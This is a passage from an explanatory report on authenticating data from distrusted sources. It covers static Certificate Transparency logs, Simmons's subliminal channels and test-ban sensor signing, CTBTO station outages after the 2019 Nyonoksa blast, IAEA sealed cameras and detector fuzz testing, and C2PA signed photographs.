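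The newer design, the Static CT API, replaces the database with ordinary files. Filippo Valsorda proposed it in 2023 and wrote Sunlight, the first software to use it. The log cuts its tree into tiles, which are files of 256 hashes or 256 certificates each. A tile of hashes is 8 KB and spans eight levels of the tree. To check one certificate among 150 million, a monitor fetches about four such tiles and works out the inclusion proof itself. A full tile never changes, so any web server can hand out copies, and the operator doesn't have to compute anything for each request.

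Sunlight also removes the long merge delay. It holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns its SCT. Chrome requires logs of this type to merge entries within a minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*.

Geomys, Valsorda's firm, runs a log called Tuscolo on one server for about $10,000 a year, including hardware and connection. Valsorda's *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the log was using two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and 260 GiB of disk. By 7 June it held 381.5 million entries in 312 GiB, according to Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026), or roughly 880 bytes per entry. IPng, which has no part in developing Sunlight, needed only slightly larger equipment. Its *Certificate Transparency* describes a virtual machine with eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and four 3.84-terabyte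 drives.

Google's TrustFabric team wrote a second program for such logs, TesseraCT, which can run on one server where its predecessor needed three. Existing logs receive about 300 certificates per second, and a test installation handled 10,000, according to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*.

MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes that the old design was so expensive. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price. It argues that even with large servers and spare copies, the databases should cost no more than $200,000 at Amazon, or less than $20,000 on dedicated machines. It adds that Amazon's cloud business is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt and would profit from a design suited to its file storage.

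MerkleMap has a stake in the matter because it sells search and monitoring of certificate logs and would have to adapt its software to the new format. Part of its argument also overlooks that Aas blamed the whole database, including both the disk space and the powerful servers needed to read from it. The new design does not tie anyone to Amazon either, since Tuscolo's files are stored on the firm's own disks. But Aas published no breakdown of the bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the old design and how much from Amazon's prices.

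Comparing a million dollars with $10,000 exaggerates what the new design saves, because Tuscolo runs on owned hardware and is much smaller than Let's Encrypt's old logs were. Let's Encrypt expected that its new logs might cost more than Tuscolo, though still far less than the old ones.

MerkleMap's technical objection is that static logs, unlike the old ones, cannot look up a proof from a certificate's hash alone. The new SCTs include the entry's position in the log, so a reader can work out which tiles to fetch. Someone who has only the hash still needs an index built by somebody else.

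Let's Encrypt has gone ahead regardless, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated on 4 September 2026, lists only logs that run on Sunlight: Sycamore and Willow for real certificates, and Twig for tests. Chrome at first required every certificate to also carry an SCT from a log of the old design, in case the new software failed in several places at once. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on Chrome's behalf that this rule be dropped, and that authorities could rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Some of that risk remains because most of the static logs that Suvorov found in March 2026 ran on either Sunlight or TesseraCT, so a fault in one program could affect many logs.

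### Larger signatures and a new kind of certificate

Two changes will make logging more expensive. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by March 2029, which Ristić expects to at least double the number of certificates. The other is the move to post-quantum signatures, which a future quantum computer should not be able to forge.

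These signatures are far larger. A common ECDSA P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, and the public key about as much. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a new US standard, the signature is 2,420 bytes and the key 1,312. A browser typically receives five signatures and two keys when it connects to a website. Two of the signatures and both keys belong to the certificates of the site and its authority, two signatures are the SCTs, and the server makes the last one during the connection. Switching to ML-DSA-44 would raise the total from about 450 bytes to 14,700, including 4,840 for the SCTs. Each log entry would also grow by at least 3,600 bytes, about four times the space an entry takes up on Tuscolo's disk today.

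Chrome has no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures from public authorities. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) instead backs Merkle Tree Certificates, a draft standard by Benjamin and colleagues. An authority places its certificates in a public tree and signs the tree head, and the website sends the browser an inclusion proof. For a tree of eight million certificates, the proof has 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. A browser that already has the tree head needs only this proof, the site's key and the server's signature, which together take about 4,500 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Logging becomes part of issuing a certificate, and an authority cannot skip it because a certificate outside the tree has no inclusion proof.

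The plan would also require countersigning for some web certificates. If the browser does not yet have the tree head, the certificate must carry at least two signatures on that tree head, one from the authority and one from a mirror that Chrome recognizes (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). A mirror keeps its own copy of the log and checks that the log only grows. Google and Cloudflare are already testing the certificates on real traffic, backing each one with an ordinary certificate in case of failure. Google intends to invite established log operators to issue the first public certificates in early 2027 and to open the scheme to other authorities in the third quarter.

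Chrome's test rules require the new logs to keep each entry for at least 14 days after the certificate expires. Operators of today's logs also delete old shards, and in estimating storage needs, Valsorda assumes they do so after a month. Anyone looking up a certificate from 2015 depends on private collections such as MerkleMap's, which holds more than 18 billion certificates going back to 2013. To check that such a collection is complete, they would also need the old log's last signed tree head and a copy of every entry it covers.

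## Signed sensors for the nuclear test ban

The owner of a domain name has good reason to look for false certificates in the public logs. Monitoring a nuclear test ban is harder because many of the instruments must be inside the countries they monitor. A country planning a secret test has access to its own stations' sensors, cables and power supply. Its rivals might want to invent evidence against it.

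Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) reduces it to a host country and a monitor that each presume the other will cheat. Both must accept the same data as evidence of whether the host has broken the treaty, and they may also have to convince an outside arbiter. Simmons assumed that a working sensor was already in place and considered only attacks on its data, such as forging, changing or resending them. His scheme does not protect against someone who deceives the sensor itself, as with the warmed thermometer in Paris.

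### Why a shared secret key fails

A monitor that installs a sealed seismometer in a host country wants to know that the readings are genuine, and the host wants to know that the device sends only the agreed readings. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a design in which the sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zero bits after a 48-bit number, and encrypts the result. The monitor decrypts each message and accepts it only if it contains the pattern. With 16 zero bits, a forger without the key who sends a random message has a 1 in 65,536 chance (2⁻¹⁶) of getting it accepted.

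The host also needs to read each message before it leaves the country. If the sensor and the monitor share one secret key, the host can read the messages only if it has the key too. But the key would also let it encrypt, so after a secret test it could replace the real data with a recording of quiet ground. The monitor could instead hand over the key after each message arrives, but then the host has to let messages out unread, and a long one might carry out a lot of information before anyone checks it. Simmons concluded that a single-key system cannot avoid this problem.

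The sensor encrypts each message with one key of a pair, and the host decrypts it with the other. The host can read every message in advance but cannot produce one that the monitor would accept.

### A message hidden in a signature

The host could read every message and still miss hidden information. In Simmons's simplest example, the cipher secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. Either way, the host decrypts the message to the reading it expected. The monitor encrypts that reading with both keys and checks which result matches the message to learn the hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In this version, each hidden bit reduces protection against forgery by one bit.

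Digital signatures can leave much more room. In the scheme of the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, the signer chooses a prime p, a base w and a private key u, and publishes k = wᵘ (mod p). To sign a message m, he picks a random number r, computes x = wʳ (mod p), and finds the y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by testing whether wᵐ = kˣxʸ (mod p). The test works for any suitable r, so the signer can use a secret message as r instead of a random number. A receiver who knows u can then solve the equation for r.

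For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, which gives k = 10. To sign the reading 20 and hide the number 7, the sensor uses 7 as r and gets x = 17 and y = 5. The host finds that both sides of the test equal 12, so the signature is valid. The monitor solves 20 = 3 × 17 + 5r (mod 22) and gets r = 7. With numbers of realistic size, detecting the hidden message would be as hard for the host as forging the signature, and the message could be as long as the reading.

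The receiver of a subliminal message needs the private key, which would also let him forge signatures. A monitor that built the sensor and chose its key already has it. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, later examined the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a relative of Elgamal's scheme. The test-ban stations went on to use DSA. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message cannot carry such a subliminal channel.

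Ten hidden bits are enough to single out one missile silo among a thousand. Simmons said he had found the flaw in a protocol for a missile treaty in the 1970s. *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, assumed that his method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions a reader who apparently knows about Cold War missiles and doubts Simmons's account of the background.

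### One link for each party

Simmons's 1988 solution chains two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, the sensor data could pass through a signing box built by the monitor and then through one built by the host. Because each party lacks the other's key, the host cannot replace a reading and the monitor cannot invent an explosion.

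According to Simmons, nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude, and none of the data have to be kept secret from any of them. One party also can't undermine the others' confidence in the data by acting alone. If a host published its own key and claimed that anyone could have signed the incriminating data, the monitor could still rely on its own signature.

### The monitoring system as built

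The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has been open for signature since September 1996. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to a factsheet from the treaty's preparatory organization, the CTBTO (2026). It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System provisionally.

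A chain with a signing box from every member would be unwieldy. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key authentication for a treaty with many parties, because it lets every member check a station's signatures without being able to forge them. A second Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also advised signing the commands sent to stations, storing recent data at the station, and dividing control of the keys among several parties. It noted that countries had yet to agree on which threats to guard against, and that the data centre in Vienna might become a single point of failure.

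The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations at the end of 2025. The table combines figures from that report with the share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024, which comes from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned | Data delivered in 2024 |
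|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | waves in the ground | 45 | 50 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | waves in the ground | 110 | 120 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 | 95.5% (particles), 87.3% (gases) |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of slides, describes how a seismic station signs its data:

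1. A security token at the station generates a private and a public key. A certificate authority receives the public key and issues a certificate for the station.
2. The station sends its data in short blocks called frames and attaches a signature to each one.
3. The data centre in Vienna and the members' national data centres fetch the certificate from a directory and check the signatures. They also consult a list of revoked certificates.
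4. If a signature fails, the data centre does not use those data to detect events.

The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers when someone opens it. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations report the state of the switch in their data stream, while radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Staff in Vienna watch for these reports.

Commands need signatures too, because a forged command could change a sensor's calibration or install a new key. Stations are supposed to authenticate every remote session before accepting instructions.

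The slides describe two safeguards. The first is signatures and station security, and the second is geophysical analysis. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. An earthquake's waves reach many stations, at times that depend on each station's distance from it. If a host replaced its live data with an old recording of quiet ground, the recording would lack the small earthquakes that neighbouring stations had just picked up. This comparison also offers some protection against false input at the sensor.

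Members receive the raw data as well as the data centre's analysis, so they can check the analysis against the data. This check matters more as software takes over part of the analysis. In 2025, a working group of member states approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that combines signals from many stations into a list of probable events, as the new starting point for the human analysts. If the program misses an event, a national data centre can still find it in the signed data.

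### Several officials for every key

A valid signature is little use if nobody knows whose key made it. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how one international organization handled this problem. They do not name the organization, but the description fits the CTBTO. It collects "environmental information" around the world from instruments in the air, the oceans and the ground, on behalf of governments that distrust one another. Its project began in early 1999 and used the US Digital Signature Standard (DSS). The test ban's monitoring system adopted DSS in the same year, according to *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a poster by Miljanovic, Marty and other CTBTO staff.

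The organization's members required that no individual control any part of the system on which trust depended. The designers first considered threshold cryptography, which splits a private key among n people so that any m of them can sign together but fewer cannot. However, several governments insisted on using DSS rather than RSA, because RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them and they did not want to help spread encryption technology. Nobody had yet produced a practical threshold version of DSS.

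So the designers applied the m-of-n rule to people instead. A team at the station watches the equipment generate a key pair, and the observers send the public key to a key management centre in a message they sign. At least m of n officers there must check the observers' signatures and approve the request before the certificate authority issues a certificate. This protects against a dishonest officer, but less completely than a divided key would, because anyone who obtained the authority's private key could issue certificates without the officers' approval.

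Each frame of continuous data reserved 40 bytes for the signature, enough for the two 20-byte numbers that make up a DSS signature. The aim was to sign as close to the sensor as possible, but this was impractical for some instruments deep underground or on the seabed. Some detectors could not produce a standard certificate request, which includes a signature to prove that the device holds the private key. For these, the observers copied the public key from the device and vouched for it.

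Other parts of the design were unfinished when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. The plan to require several people to issue the same command had not been implemented. A station with an outdated revocation list might accept commands from someone who had lost authorization, so the organization limited the number of stations that any one person could command. Routine maintenance could set off the intrusion alarm, so staff had to compare each alarm with the published work schedule.

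By then, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but people disliked the system. Those who said they understood it were satisfied that it did its job, but they complained about the procedures, the computing load and the awkward software. Those who did not understand it tended to think the benefit did not justify the effort. These impressions come from interviews, because the results of a user survey were not yet available. The paper concluded that the technology had not created trust by itself. It depended on the many stations, countries and staff that the organization already had.

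### Upkeep and cost

The signatures have needed replacing because the original version of DSS relied on the hash function SHA-1 and 1,024-bit keys, neither of which is now considered secure. Sandia's slides from 2014 list the newer ECDSA signatures, but Miljanovic and colleagues report that the CTBTO was still introducing them at individual stations in 2018, including ones in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The maker of the usual security token had also announced the end of production in 2017. It cost more than €1,000, and the CTBTO found an alternative for €56.

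Labour is the larger burden. According to the poster, handling keys and certificates often causes problems when the software is installed at a station. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still training operators to generate keys, request certificates and install them on each make of equipment, as described in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

All this is a small part of the network's cost. The CTBTO had a budget of $139 million in 2025. It has received about $3.15 billion since 1997, of which $558 million went into installing and upgrading stations, or about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations installed by mid-2025. Host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, but the CTBTO pays to authenticate and transmit their data. Some poorer countries struggle to pay their share, and the European Union and several governments have helped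 keep stations working. Money is likely to remain tight because members agreed not to increase the budget for 2026 and 2027, even to cover inflation.

### Nyonoksa, August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near the Russian village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Russia's atomic energy corporation, Rosatom, said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Outside analysts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Rofer (2020) writes that the accident seems to have happened while a crew was lifting the missile's reactor from the seabed.

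Russia had seven radionuclide stations in the monitoring system. The two closest to the site, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. A simulation published by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, showed the plume reaching these two towns on 10 and 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019). VOA News' *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (2019) reports that two more stations stopped transmitting on 13 August. By that day only two of the seven were still sending data, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019), which used information supplied to the magazine *Arms Control Today*. The fifth station that had stopped was at Zalesovo, in the Altai region.

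Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. Both points had merit, because the treaty was not in force and nobody claimed that Russia had tested a nuclear bomb. On 20 August, Zerbo announced that the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling", or sending the missing data. He praised the Russian operators for their cooperation, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019).

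The physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated the probability that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, summarizes his finding that such failures were "extraordinarily unlikely", and even less likely just after a nearby radiological accident.

A rough calculation from the network's own figures supports the same conclusion. Particle-detecting stations failed to deliver 4.47% of their data in 2024. If each of seven stations is silent for that share of the time, and they fail independently, the probability that at least five are silent at any given moment is about 1 in 290,000. The Russian stations may have been less reliable, but even if each had been silent a fifth of the time, the probability would be only about 1 in 210.

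These numbers make a coincidence of separate breakdowns less likely, but Russia blamed the network, and one network fault can cut off several stations at once. The timing and location of the outages make a single fault less plausible. The stations dropped out on different days, and Bushuev and Lasica (2019) report in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, a US graduate school, noted that the stations most likely to detect the plume were the ones that were down. The evidence for a deliberate shutdown is therefore strong but circumstantial.

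### What a signature can do about missing data

A host that wants to hide an event can forge data, replay old data or send nothing. Signatures make the first two difficult. Crawford and Chadwick explain that an attacker who cuts off a station needs the signing key to fill the gap with invented data, and that each message contains information that exposes a replay. The data centre expects data from every station, so the host can keep the content from the other members but cannot hide the gap. Lewis saw value in this, writing after Nyonoksa that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification".

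A gap alone proves little, however, because gaps are common. In 2024 the primary seismic stations failed to deliver 12% of their data, or about three hours a day on average. The CTBTO attributes much of its communication links' 2025 downtime to long power cuts and building work at stations. Peleduy and Bilibino were on that year's list of stations undergoing major renovation. Investigators need records of ordinary failures to recognize an unusual one, much as the Paris investigators needed the normal betting volumes.

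Backfilled data are harder to trust because a signature does not by itself show when it was made. Normally a station's data reach Vienna almost immediately and other countries soon have copies, so it is too late to substitute anything. While the connection is down, a host with access to the equipment has days in which it could feed false measurements to the signing token. It would still have to get past the intrusion switch, and its false data would have to agree with what other stations recorded. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center, thought it likely that the silent stations had kept recording without passing on the results. If so, the data sent later could have been complete and genuine.

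Independent sensors can make up for some of what one country withholds. Four stations of the monitoring system detected an event coinciding with the Nyonoksa explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Lewis argued that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is stronger for detecting an explosion than for identifying its cause. To identify the device, analysts needed a list of the radioactive isotopes it released, and the published list came from Russia's own weather service, Roshydromet. It included isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum, which confirmed that nuclear fission had occurred but revealed little else about the design.

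Outsiders can learn more when a plume crosses borders. In 2017, detectors throughout Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. Wind patterns pointed to the Mayak nuclear plant in southwestern Russia, and an analysis of stable ruthenium isotopes collected with the radioactive ones later supported this, according to Rofer. Identifying the source took two years. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that Mayak and Russian officials still denied responsibility.

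## Sealed cameras in nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors measure the uranium or plutonium in a plant, seal the containers and leave cameras running, which mostly record that nothing has happened. If the inspectors return three months later and find every seal intact and no sign on the recordings that anyone moved a container, they can still rely on their old measurements. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

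Refuelling a light water reactor, the most common kind, can take weeks, so the IAEA leaves cameras and radiation detectors to record it in place of inspectors. Some of these devices send their data straight to the agency, and inspectors review the rest on site. Even an hour's gap in the recording matters, because it may be long enough to remove a container.

In September 2014 the IAEA had 1,250 cameras in 250 facilities in 33 countries, with about 420 of the cameras connected remotely to its Vienna headquarters, according to its *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. It used about 20,000 metal seals a year and had about 1,000 fibre-optic seals in place. An undated IAEA page, probably more recent, lists more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 installed seals. The 20,000 and 23,000 figures are not comparable, because the first counts seals used in a year and the second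 counts seals in place.

### From the image sensor outwards

By mid-2025, the IAEA had almost finished switching to cameras based on two models, the DCM-C5 and the DCM-A1, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The DCM-C5 has a 5-megapixel image sensor. The new generation of cameras can cover 180 degrees without moving, so one may replace four older ones.

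Electronics close to the sensor sign the images before they leave the housing. The IAEA says three layers of cryptography keep the data authentic and confidential, but it does not describe each layer. A secure core with tamper detection protects the sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys.

The agency does not say what the core does when it detects an intruder. Sandia has designed a similar device for tracking warheads. Its enclosure destroys the private key when it detects an intruder, according to slides by Brotz (2019), *CoCIM Data Authentication*. The intruder then has no key to sign false data with, but inspectors can still check everything the device signed earlier. The device also numbers its messages so that inspectors can detect deletions.

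The camera sits inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that shows or reports that someone has opened it. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes the DCM-C5's housing as anodized aluminium with optical fibres in the walls. Anodizing covers the metal with an oxide layer that has a different texture, so a cut should be easy to see. The fibres carry light, and a drill that cuts one interrupts the light. A seal on the lid would not detect drilling, because the lid stays closed. The camera also has long-lasting batteries, so the host cannot stop it just by switching off the electricity.

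Ordinary work in a nuclear plant can scratch or break an enclosure, and an inspector then has to decide whether the damage is from tampering. The inspector may be unable to see the back or underside of a large cabinet. Fibres and other active sensors avoid this problem but need power. Smartt and Gastelum warned that new technology could help attackers defeat both seals and enclosures.

The equipment rarely fails. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments had an availability above 99.9%, calculated by dividing failures by the number of times the agency used a system. The test-ban organization uses a different measure for its stations, the share of data delivered.

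Inspectors now have a deep-learning program to help them review the images. The IAEA has authorized it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

### How inspectors check a seal

The traditional metal seal has unique markings inside, which the agency records before use. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. Each seal works only once, and the agency may not learn of tampering until the seal arrives.

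Inspectors can check the fibre-optic COBRA seal on the spot. They photograph its unique pattern after installing it and compare that photograph with a new one on each visit. One version has particles of hematite, an iron mineral, embedded in its body, and cutting into the body disturbs their arrangement.

The agency is gradually replacing the metal seal with one that inspectors can verify in place. It has also begun to replace its older electronic seal, and by mid-2025 the replacement was in use at eight facilities in four countries. For halls full of spent-fuel casks, the agency uses laser curtains that detect anyone entering the storage area, so it doesn't have to seal each cask separately. It had installed these curtains at five facilities by the end of 2024.

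### A photograph in front of the lens

A signing camera is as open to false input as the thermometer in Paris was. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 Sandia paper, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out that the camera's signature will not expose a photograph of the scene placed in front of the lens. A video could work too. If someone plays yesterday's recording on a screen in front of the camera, the camera will produce new images with today's date and valid signatures.

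One partial remedy is to place each camera in another camera's view. A clock in the scene helps less, because the clock's owner can set it to any time.

Someone can more easily substitute a false picture when the camera has to be far from the scene. In a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, radiation can damage the camera's electronics. Baldwin, Sweatt and Thomas, in *Standoff Video Surveillance for High Radiation Applications*, proposed leaving only mirrors inside the cell and relaying the image through a pipe to a camera behind the wall. The pipe and mirrors are then outside the camera's enclosure, and someone could insert a different picture anywhere along the light's path.

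The Sandia engineers' answer was to send light in the opposite direction. Lamps near the camera shine spots of light onto the scene. The spots change unpredictably in colour, brightness or timing, and software checks the images for the same changes. A forger would have to detect each change and add it to the false picture immediately. The light has to fall on the scene itself. If it only joins the image at the far end of the pipe, it shows that the pipe is intact, but a photograph can still fool the camera as easily as it could fool any other camera.

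The engineers built a mock-up with a DCM-C5, a two-metre light path and three mirrors, and pointed it at a toolbox. A blue spot from one of the four lamps was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, which showed that the light could reach the scene. They had not yet synchronized the lamps with the camera or automated the search for the spots, and they reported no attempt to fool the system.

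Some cameras in high-radiation areas are analogue and cannot sign their images. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes two alternatives that the IAEA was testing. One is a chip that monitors the camera's wiring for changes. The other identifies the camera by the faint noise pattern that each image sensor leaves in its pictures. Early results were promising, but the noise pattern shows only which camera took a picture, so it would not reveal that someone had held a photograph in front of the right camera.

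### Instruments altered before use

Inspectors also need to check that an instrument has not been altered before they rely on it. Under New START, a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. Hashing the instrument's main program would not reveal changes to its hardware or to other software that the program calls.

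Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, tested a method that covers the whole instrument. The journal *Science & Global Security* published the work in 2025. Fuzz testing means giving a system random inputs to see how it behaves. For a radiation detector, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before handing over the detector, the inspector measures a weak caesium source 100 times for 30 seconds each, with random settings and sometimes a random clock time. She keeps the sequence secret.
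2. The host has the detector for a while and may tamper with it.
3. The inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings and compares each new energy spectrum with the old one.

Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra never match exactly. To measure how far they differ, the researchers used

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)² / (xⱼ + yⱼ),

where J is the number of energy channels, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the two counts in channel j. If both counts should be about 1,000, chance alone typically makes them differ by about 45, which contributes roughly 1 to the sum. If an altered detector counts 1,100 instead of 1,000, the channel contributes about 4.8. A result well above 1 therefore suggests that something has changed.

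The researchers then took the role of the host and added hidden code that duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm, the agreed hour of an imaginary inspection. This would let a host remove 10% of a warhead's nuclear material and still show the expected count. But the random clock times used in the test also triggered the code. Of the 100 measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while none had done so with an unaltered detector.

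In another attack, the code adjusted the total count towards an expected value. This time 70 measurements exceeded the threshold, which the researchers had raised to 4 to allow for variation probably caused by changes in the surroundings, such as temperature. The first measurement with the unaltered detector was also abnormally high, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

A more careful cheat would write code that acts only when the detector picks up uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with uranium and plutonium sources, although this would make the procedure harder to carry out.

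The method also requires measurements from before the host had the detector, so an inspector who later thinks of a new test has nothing to compare its results with. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) therefore ran the same random settings on a suspect detector and on a "golden copy", a similar detector that has never left the inspector's laboratory. They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them at least 40 years old. The hidden code was active only on Sundays, when it duplicated each gamma ray with a probability of one half. The random clock times covered a week, so about one measurement in seven triggered the code.

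Ordinary differences between the detectors produced values of about 3 to 15, so a threshold of 2 would have been useless. The tampering showed up when the researchers plotted the values against one of the settings, the pulse width. The normal measurements formed a curve, and the altered ones lay clearly above it. The altered ones were hard to pick out in plots against the order of the measurements or the detector's gain.

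The evidence is promising, but it comes from three detectors and a large alteration, and the researchers judged the results by eye. They have not yet measured how well the comparison works with smaller changes, such as the 10% in the earlier study. A damaged detector or different conditions in the two places may also cause an alarm. If someone at the factory had altered the golden copy in the same way, the comparison would not detect the alteration.

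### Iran since June 2025

Israel began attacking nuclear facilities in Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% usual for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report.

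Iran suspended cooperation in July. It allowed visits to some undamaged sites after an agreement in September, but ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. The agency had recently been able to inspect only one of Iran's declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

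The agency has used commercial satellite images for other sites. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Satellite images cannot show what is inside the vehicles.

Since February 2021, the agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It cannot say how many centrifuges Iran now has or whether production has stopped.

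The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while it faces the threat of attack. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

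In Ukraine, fighting has also kept inspectors away from some facilities, but the IAEA says its cameras, seals and remote connections have played a vital part in maintaining continuity of knowledge there. This works only while the equipment keeps running and its data can reach the agency.

If inspectors return to the damaged Iranian sites, they can measure any uranium they find and compare it with the June 2025 estimate of 440.9 kg. That estimate is partly a calculation, because inspectors had verified only 432.9 kg. If some uranium is missing, it may be under rubble, or somebody may have moved it. Iran is obliged to report where the material is, but the agency has no continuous record of its own to check that account against.

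## News cameras that sign photographs, and the Nikon failure of 2025

The IAEA owns its cameras and seals them against tampering by the plant's operator. A press photographer usually has sole control of her camera, and the editor who receives her pictures may never have met her. Anyone who wants to look for weaknesses can buy the same model.

Canon, Nikon and Sony now sign photographs under a shared standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The group formed in 2021, and its members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. It publicly calls its signed records Content Credentials.

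### How the camera builds a manifest

Version 2.3 of the standard, published by C2PA (2026), gives the example of a photographer with a signing camera. When she takes a picture, the camera does four things:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One may give the camera model and location, another may hold a thumbnail, and one has to hold a hash of the image.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
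3. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file.

The hash of the image, which the standard calls a hard binding, ties the manifest to one picture. If a forger darkens the smoke in a photograph of an air raid, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If he replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if he changes the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid.

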